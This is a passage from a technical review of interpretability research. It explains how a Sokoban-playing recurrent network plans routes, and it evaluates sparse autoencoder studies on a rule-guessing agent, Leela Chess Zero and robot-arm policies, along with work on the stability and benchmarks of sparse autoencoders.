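The 59 channels in the top three rows are called path channels. Some are short-term, covering roughly the next 10 steps, and others are long-term, covering steps from about 10 to 50. This allows the network to plan for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. The later push is stored in a long-term channel and moves to a short-term one after the earlier push.

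The network builds a route in the following way:

1. **Start.** The convolutions that process the screen activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. **Extend.** Small blocks of weights, the plan extension kernels, copy an activation to the next square in the channel's direction. Others copy it to the square before. A route can therefore grow forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Weaker kernels pass it to a channel for another direction, which produces a turn.
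3. **Stop.** Walls, targets and the squares next to boxes contribute negative values, which keep the route from running on.
4. **Drop bad routes.** The extension kernels copy negative values too. A negative value at a wall travels back along the route that led there and erases it.
5. **Choose.** At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another, and the strongest remains.
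6. **Act.** The agent-movement channels copy the box's route, shifted to the square from which the agent must push, and add a path to get there. The next-move channels pick out the step at the agent's current square, and the output layers turn it into an action.

After each move, the new screen adds values of the opposite sign at the new positions of the agent and the box, which removes the completed step from the plan.

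### A short route worked by hand

In this example, a box has two empty squares to its right, followed by a target. One empty square separates the box from a wall below it. The agent can get behind the box to push it right or down. The following numbers are invented, and the example leaves out turns and the details of the gates.

The screen gives a constant input of 0.5 to the "right" and "down" channels at the box, and to "right" at the square before the target. The wall holds "down" at −1. At each update, a channel's new value at a square is its constant input plus its previous values at the squares before and after it in the channel's direction. This sum is limited to between −1 and 1. Negative inputs cancel any activation that spreads past the ends of the route.

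| Update | Right, at the box | Right, 1st empty square | Right, 2nd empty square | Down, at the box | Down, below the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |

At the first update, the forward chain from the box and the backward chain from the target meet on the square between them, but "right" and "down" are still tied at the box. By the second update, "right" has risen to 1, and the negative value from the wall has reached the box and reduced "down" to 0. The network has therefore dropped the dead end without a separate backtracking procedure.

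If both directions led to a target, extension alone would leave both active. Suppose "right" starts at 1 and "down" at 0.9, and each update lowers the weaker one by the gap between them. "Down" then falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.6, so a small lead quickly decides which direction is chosen.

### Testing the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the grouping by erasing the channels' memory of the previous step. They set the old values to zero and let the network recompute the channels from the current screen, which keeps the activations closer to normal than holding the channels at zero would. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing that of the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. Erasing the memory of a random 37 path channels still reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the difference isn't due only to the number of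 channels erased.

They then edited channels to change the agent's next move. Editing the pooled next-move channels succeeded in 99.7 percent of cases, which is unsurprising because these channels feed the output layers directly. The box-movement channels are a better test, and editing them succeeded in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent for the older box probe. The researchers conclude that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because they also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The evidence for this is weak for boxes, since the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap. The gap is much larger for the agent's own moves, at 53.2 percent for the channels and 20.7 percent for the probe.

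Other experiments tested single steps of the mechanism. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. To test how the network drops bad routes, the researchers searched 512 levels for moments when part of a plan faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 percent for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as choosing between directions.

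The most convincing test checked whether the agent would make a predicted mistake. If the first route to connect wins, the agent should choose a longer route over a shorter one when the longer one has a head start. The researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it took the shorter. The network normally prefers short routes because they connect sooner, and its path activations do not seem to include a penalty for length.

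An experiment on bigger boards, where activations fade before a long route is complete, is harder to interpret. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let the network solve winding levels as large as 25 by 25 squares, up from 15 by 15. This fits the account, but the change affected all channels, and strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well. The paper's main text also says that a factor of 1.4 solved a 40-by-40 level, but its appendix says that 1.2 solved it and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.

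### Plan or search

The three studies agree that the network stores a plan and acts on it, but they differ on whether it searches. Bush and colleagues say its method resembles a parallel search from both ends. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value. They had found no separate value for each plan, and the number of thinking steps a level needed was only weakly related to how much work a standard search program had to do on it.

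The 2025 paper reports that several partial routes can coexist, and that their activations work somewhat like values, because targets strengthen them and obstacles weaken them. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The experiment with the two routes suggests a more limited description, in which the routes compete and the first to arrive with enough strength wins. The network need not work out the reward each route would bring.

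### What remains unexplained

The account covers the main steps of the plan but not the whole network. It does not explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can change the plan for no apparent reason.

Even the labelled channels are only partly explained. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves. For box-movement channels, adding future moves raised the average correlation between predicted and real activations from 0.21 to 0.66, but much of the variation remained unexplained. Some of it may come from routes that the network evaluated and discarded, which the labels can't include. Averaging also makes the extension kernels look tidier than they are individually. Many show the expected pattern, but most are shifted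 or include extra squares.

To reach this account, the researchers had to inspect every channel by hand, notice that many are offset from the board by a square or two, and allow for channels that signal a move with negative values. Some of their published notes on channels end in question marks. They also wrote a program that labels each channel by how well it predicts later moves, and used it to check four more networks trained from different starting weights. On the original network, the program's box and agent labels matched the manual ones with an F1 of 73.7 percent. All four new networks had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the same inhibition between directions. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

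Reading the plan from channels may still depend on the network keeping the board's grid layout. Each square has its own place in the agent's memory, and the same weights apply everywhere, so one kernel can represent "one square to the right" for the entire board. In a network that stores the board as a single list of numbers, the route and the kernel may not be visible in this form. A plan can exist without recurrent memory. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet, a convolutional network that computes everything afresh at each step, and a probe predicted its box moves with an F1 of 84.5 percent. But that network also keeps the board's layout, and none of the three studies tested a transformer on Sokoban.

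### What a decision tree could have shown

A tree fitted to map the board to this agent's moves might capture local rules, such as not pushing a box into a corner. Planning a route is much harder to express as a tree, because a wall anywhere on the board can change the best next move, and because a tree has no kernel to apply the same rule at every square and would have to learn it separately for each one.

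A tree without memory also can't copy the agent's circling. When the agent completes a circle, the board is the same as before, but the network's memory has changed, and the agent eventually does something else. The tree always chooses the same move for the same board, so it would either never complete the circle or repeat it until time ran out. Since the agent spends only some of its steps circling, the tree could match most of the agent's moves and still fail levels that the agent solves. Thinking steps, which improve the network's choices, couldn't improve the tree's.

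Giving the tree the hidden activations would not necessarily help. A very small tree could match the agent almost perfectly by picking the strongest of the four pooled next-move channels, but it would leave out the plan. A tree given the box-movement channels could show how a planned push becomes a move, but not how the network found the route. A finite-state machine could include memory, but it would need a separate state for every combination of arrows on the board. The channels are easier to read because they keep the plan in separate pieces, one for each square and direction.

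## Sparse autoencoders in transformer policies for a rule-guessing game, chess and robots

In the Sokoban network, single channels were as readable as the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), probably because the network's gates treat each channel separately. Transformers usually lack such gates, and their layers add their outputs into one vector per token. A quantity need not be stored in a single entry of that vector, so an SAE could be more useful here. Researchers have tried SAEs on the policies below, though some are not transformers and some did not learn from reward.

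| Policy | Network | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-guessing agent | transformer | imitation of a program's moves, then reward |
| Leela Chess Zero | convolutional | games against itself |
| OpenVLA and π0.5 (robots) | transformers | imitation of recorded demonstrations |

The robot policies serve only as a comparison, but researchers have tested their latents much more thoroughly than those of the other two.

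### A loss that includes the agent's actions

In the Game of Hidden Rules, the player moves objects from a board into four buckets, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects each move. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* uses two rules:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| circle | 0 | 1 |
| star | 1 | 3 |
| square | 2 | 0 |
| triangle | 3 | 2 |

No shape goes into the same bucket under both rules, so a single move reveals the rule. A perfect player makes a mistake on the first move in half of the episodes and none after that. The agent receives the board and up to eight earlier rounds, then picks a bucket and the coordinates of an object. It first learned by imitation to pick squares that contain an object, then learned to use the feedback through 10,000 episodes of A2C. In the games the researchers show, it tries rule 2 first and switches to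 rule 1 if the move fails.

They then froze the policy and trained an SAE on its activations z at the tokens where it makes a choice. The loss has three terms:

loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖c‖₁ + α‖G(c) − ℓ‖².

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction and sparsity losses. In the third, ℓ is the agent's action scores, G is a linear model trained together with the SAE to predict them from the code c, and α is 0.1.

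The extra term helps the SAE keep small activations that have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose a direction has a strength of only 0.3 when active, but raises one action score by 4. With λ = 0.8, a latent that reproduced it fully would add 0.24 to the sparsity penalty and remove only 0.09 from the reconstruction error, so an ordinary SAE drops it. With the extra term, dropping it also adds 0.1 · 4² = 1.6 to the loss, so the SAE keeps it.

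However, the term rewards any latent that helps G predict the scores, even if the network does not use that latent's direction. In the corridors, a latent for the lamp would help G as much as one for the wall. G is also a separate model, and the network's later layers never receive the code. Feeding ẑ through those layers and comparing the resulting scores would tie the term more closely to the network's computation.

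The term also makes the main test easier to pass, because the researchers checked whether latents identify the shape and bucket the agent chose, and the action scores already contain much of that information. They report no SAE trained without the term, so its contribution to the results is unknown.

### Latents for moves or for rules

For each shape and bucket, the researchers selected every latent that signalled the agent's choice of it with at least 80 percent precision. They then measured each group's recall, counting a decision as found if at least one selected latent was active. On 10,000 held-out samples, recall averaged 100 percent for buckets and 78.5 percent for shapes.

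Recall for buckets was perfect, but when any latent in a bucket's group was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3 percent of the time. A group can have low precision even if each of its latents is precise. Suppose four latents are all active on the same 80 correct decisions, and each is also active on 20 wrong ones where the other three are inactive. Each latent has a precision of 80 percent, but the group is active on 80 correct and 80 wrong decisions, so its precision is 50 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the group measure can hide such redundancy.

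They also describe individual latents. One is active at the start of episodes in which the agent puts a circle into bucket 1. About half of these moves succeed, as one would expect if the agent were first guessing that rule 2 applies. Another is active when the agent correctly puts a square into bucket 2, following rule 1. The researchers interpret these latents as parts of a strategy in which the agent tries one rule and switches if it fails.

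The latents may just represent moves. Each combination of shape and bucket belongs to only one rule, so a latent for "square into bucket 2" will always co-occur with rule 1, even if it contains no information about the rule. A latent for rule 1 should be active for all four of that rule's combinations.

An intervention could help separate the two, but the researchers report none. After a rejection rules out rule 2, an experimenter could raise the latent for "circle into bucket 1" and watch what the agent does with a star. The star should go into bucket 3 if the latent represents a belief in rule 2, but should still go into bucket 1, as rule 1 requires, if the latent represents only the move.

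### Better and worse lines of chess

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, looked for features of plans in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search uses both to choose a move. The network learned by playing against itself, training on the moves the search favoured and the results of the games.

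Poupart compared lines of play that start from the same position. The better line followed the moves that the network itself preferred, and the worse lines avoided them. "Better" therefore reflects the network's judgement, not an independent check of the moves. His SAE divided its latents into shared ones, u, and differentiating ones, d. With + for the better line and − for the worse one, he added this term to the loss:

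‖u⁺ − u⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first part is zero if the shared latents have the same values on both lines. The second is zero if no differentiating latent is active on both. For example, d⁺ = (1, 0) and d⁻ = (0, 3) add nothing, while d⁺ = (1, 0) and d⁻ = (2, 3) add 2. Another part of the loss trained a linear probe to tell the two lines apart from d alone.

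Poupart named two features from the boards on which they were most active. One seemed to concern protection, and in one position it was active on the king, on a safe square and on the path between them. The other seemed to concern threats by rooks. He says he cherry-picked these examples. He also shows features of little use, including one that responded mainly to the corner square a1 and one that was active almost everywhere on a board from one game but inactive on another board.

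A probe on the differentiating latents hardly distinguished better lines from worse ones, with an F1 score of 0.566 compared with 0.537 for the shared latents. Guessing would score about 0.5 if both kinds of line were equally common. Poupart did not intervene on any latent, so it is unknown whether the rook feature affects Leela's moves. The evidence for plans is much weaker than in Sokoban, where researchers wrote new routes into the network and the agent followed them.

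### Zeroing latents while a robot acts

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did intervene in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They tested two policies that control a robot arm, OpenVLA and π0.5, on simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. π0.5 has a backbone that processes the camera images and the instruction, and an action expert that produces the movements.

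In the first test, with the SAEs spliced in, π0.5 still succeeded in at least 95 percent of attempts. OpenVLA's success fell from 68 percent to almost zero at three of the four layers tested and to 34.8 percent at the last layer, although the SAEs explained at least 91 percent of the variance. OpenVLA chooses each component of a movement from 256 discrete values, and a small error in the activations can change that choice. The robot then typically stopped moving and stayed stuck because it kept receiving the same image. Splicing revealed little in the Heist agent, where the score was nearly perfect, but here it showed that SAEs with low reconstruction error can still make a policy fail.

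Testing every latent on an acting robot would take too long, so Jin and colleagues ranked latents by how sharply their activation changed at events that might matter, such as grasping or releasing. They identified these events by finding turning points in the arm's path and grouping the recurring ones. For comparison, they also chose latents with a high average activation and random ones from the remaining live latents.

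They zeroed one latent at a time with the edit

z′ = z + D(c′ − c),

where c′ is the code with that latent at zero and D is the decoder. This removes only the latent's own contribution and leaves the SAE's reconstruction error out of the policy, which matters in OpenVLA. The table gives success rates, with ranges over four layers for π0.5.

| Part of the policy | No edit | Event latents | High average over the task | Random live latents |
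|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, backbone | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | 0–15.2% | 0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

The OpenVLA figure for event latents is an average over five latents, each zeroed in separate attempts. Three of them accounted for nearly all of the drop in success, so each of these must have lowered it by roughly 30 percentage points. Random live latents are a weak control, because zeroing a latent that is rarely active changes little. Latents with a high average activation are a better control, because zeroing them removes something substantial throughout the task, yet this lowered success by only 4.5 points. The timing of a latent's activity therefore helped to identify important latents in OpenVLA.

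In the action expert, success collapsed whichever ranking Jin and colleagues used. They interpret this as broad sensitivity to changes rather than as evidence of latents for particular events. Some of the damage probably builds up over time. In a test at the expert's last layer, they used only starting positions from which the unedited robot succeeded. Zeroing an event latent throughout reduced success to 16.7 percent, but zeroing it only in roughly the last 30 steps reduced success to 71.1 percent. Zeroing a random latent in those steps reduced it to 91.7 percent.

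The event latents were also not specific to their tasks. Jin and colleagues suppressed latents both in the task whose events were used to select them and in a different task. Success fell by 17.8 points in the first case and 17.3 in the second for OpenVLA, and by 24.0 and 26.9 points for the action expert. A latent chosen because it changes when the robot grasps a particular cup may therefore be involved in handling objects generally, so the event's name does not reliably describe what the latent does.

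### Changes of equal size in other directions

Jin and colleagues also compared SAE latents with other directions. They reduced the best event latent by 40 percent, measured how far this moved the activations at each step, and then moved the activations equally far along each alternative direction. One alternative was a principal component, a direction along which activations vary strongly. Another was the difference in means, which is the average activation near events minus the average at other times. For the random control, they drew 64 random directions and used the one that ranked highest by the same event score.

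| Direction changed | OpenVLA success | π0.5 action expert success |
|---|---|---|
| none | 72.0% | 99.0% |
| SAE latent | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| principal component | 73.0% | 79.5% |
| single activation | 71.0% | 83.0% |
| random direction | 70.5% | 89.0% |
| difference in means | 72.5% | 90.5% |

In the action expert, changing the SAE latent lowered success by 22 points, while changing a random direction lowered it by 10, so general damage can explain less than half the drop. Changing the principal component did nearly as much harm as changing the SAE latent, with overlapping confidence intervals. In OpenVLA, none of these milder changes affected success, so it remains unclear whether the three important OpenVLA latents would affect success more than other equally large changes at full strength.

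A lower success rate shows that an edit did harm, but not what the latent represents. Jin and colleagues therefore also measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. Amplifying one event-ranked latent by half made the robot lift the bowl 7.2 centimetres higher, and every attempt still succeeded. In another task, amplifying a randomly drawn latent added 6.1 centimetres, so the ranking was not necessary to find a latent with this effect. A third latent increased lift during the bowl task, but not when the robot was given an unrelated instruction. It could adjust a movement already under way, a weaker effect than producing the movement.

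### Dictionaries that change between training runs

SAE training starts from random weights, so repeated runs can produce different latents. Jin and colleagues trained three SAEs each for OpenVLA and the action expert. Any two SAEs for the same layer shared at most two of their top five event latents. Yet zeroing the top three event latents in each of the action expert's three SAEs reduced average success by 67 to 89 points.

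Researchers usually compare two dictionaries by measuring the cosine similarity between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) pairs the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counts a pair as shared if it appears in both pairings with a similarity above 0.7 in each.

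Most of the evidence on whether SAE latents reappear across training runs comes from language models. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that two runs shared only about 30 percent of their latents. The share depends heavily on settings such as the number of latents active at a time. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 percent of latents were stable with 64 active, about 56 percent with 128, and almost none with 256. It also found that statistics from a single run can predict fairly well which latents will reappear, so researchers could screen out doubtful ones without training many SAEs.

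Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable latents carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. Unstable latents can still reflect real structure, because several of them may together cover the same few dimensions in every run.

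For example, one SAE might have latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three dimensions, but the highest similarity between latents from different SAEs is 0.67, so no latents count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. A researcher could reasonably claim that the network uses this three-dimensional space, but not that it uses any one of the six directions. Different latents in the action expert may also have had similar effects because they span the same space, though Jin and colleagues did not test this.

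### Benchmarks and random baselines

A reproducible dictionary can still be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) created artificial activations from known features and trained four types of SAE on them. Three types explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features.

On activations from real networks, whose true features are unknown, they compared trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. The random versions scored about the same as the trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), predicting concepts from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the network's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Trained SAEs may still contain better features, but these scores barely show it. The same control would be useful for the rule-guessing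 agent. If large groups of latents from a random dictionary also reached high recall for shapes and buckets, the trained SAE's recall would mean little.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs in language models, and found other faults. Two of its measures remove the latents most associated with a concept and check whether that concept disappears. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as the SAE trained for longer, as though training made it worse. On one of the two, a perfect dictionary for artificial data also scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When four variants of a single design were compared, only seven of 34 measures showed differences clearly larger than the random variation between and within training runs, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. Chanin still thinks the problem can be solved.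 The most reliable measure in his audit used 113 datasets, while a similar but noisier one used five.

### Simpler methods and the case for SAEs

SAEs also need to be compared with methods that take less compute. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) makes this comparison in a model that estimates the properties of galaxies, rather than in a language model or a policy. The model's inputs are images and maps that mark where a galaxy lies. A misplaced map makes the model underestimate the galaxy's brightness, and Kendiukhov tried to correct the estimate by adding a direction to the activations.

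Directions built from 15 different SAEs recovered between 26.0 and 74.7 percent of the lost brightness. All 15 beat a random direction of equal length, which recovered 13.4 percent. But the difference in means, which takes one subtraction to compute, recovered 64.3 percent, more than 13 of the 15 SAE directions. Changing only the random seed moved the result by up to 18.4 points, and better reconstruction did not predict greater recovery. Kendiukhov concludes that a causal test of a single SAE is weak evidence about the method. The latents named in the chess and rule-guessing agents come from one SAE each and have not passed a causal test.

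In the π0.5 action expert, by contrast, the SAE latent had a much larger effect than the difference in means. However, the two tests differ, because almost any disturbance can make a robot fail, while repairing an estimate requires a direction that pushes the estimate the right way.

The main argument for SAEs is that they need no labels, unlike a difference in means or a linear probe. They can therefore suggest quantities that researchers had not listed in advance and can test with other methods. Jin and colleagues make a similarly limited claim, calling their procedure a practical starting point and SAEs an imperfect basis for interventions.

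An SAE can also help monitor a policy without showing how it works. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) used SAE latents from OpenVLA to predict whether the robot would complete its task. In comparisons between a failed attempt and a successful one, the predictor gave the failed attempt a higher risk score 81 percent of the time using latents and 80 percent using the original activations, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The SAE therefore kept the useful information without clearly adding to it. At one alarm threshold, the predictor using latents warned of 55 percent of failures while the robot could still recover, and raised false alarms in 25 percent of successful attempts.

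Unlike raw activations, individual latents can indicate what is going wrong. Of the 30 attempts in which latent 480 was most active, 29 failed, and the researchers saw the robot hovering almost motionless near its target. These failures came from four different tasks, so the latent doesn't just respond to one difficult task. Rogers and colleagues did not change the latent during an attempt, so it may only detect that the robot has stalled. Suppressing it just before a stall, and comparing the result with that of an equally large change in another direction, would show whether it contributes to the failure.
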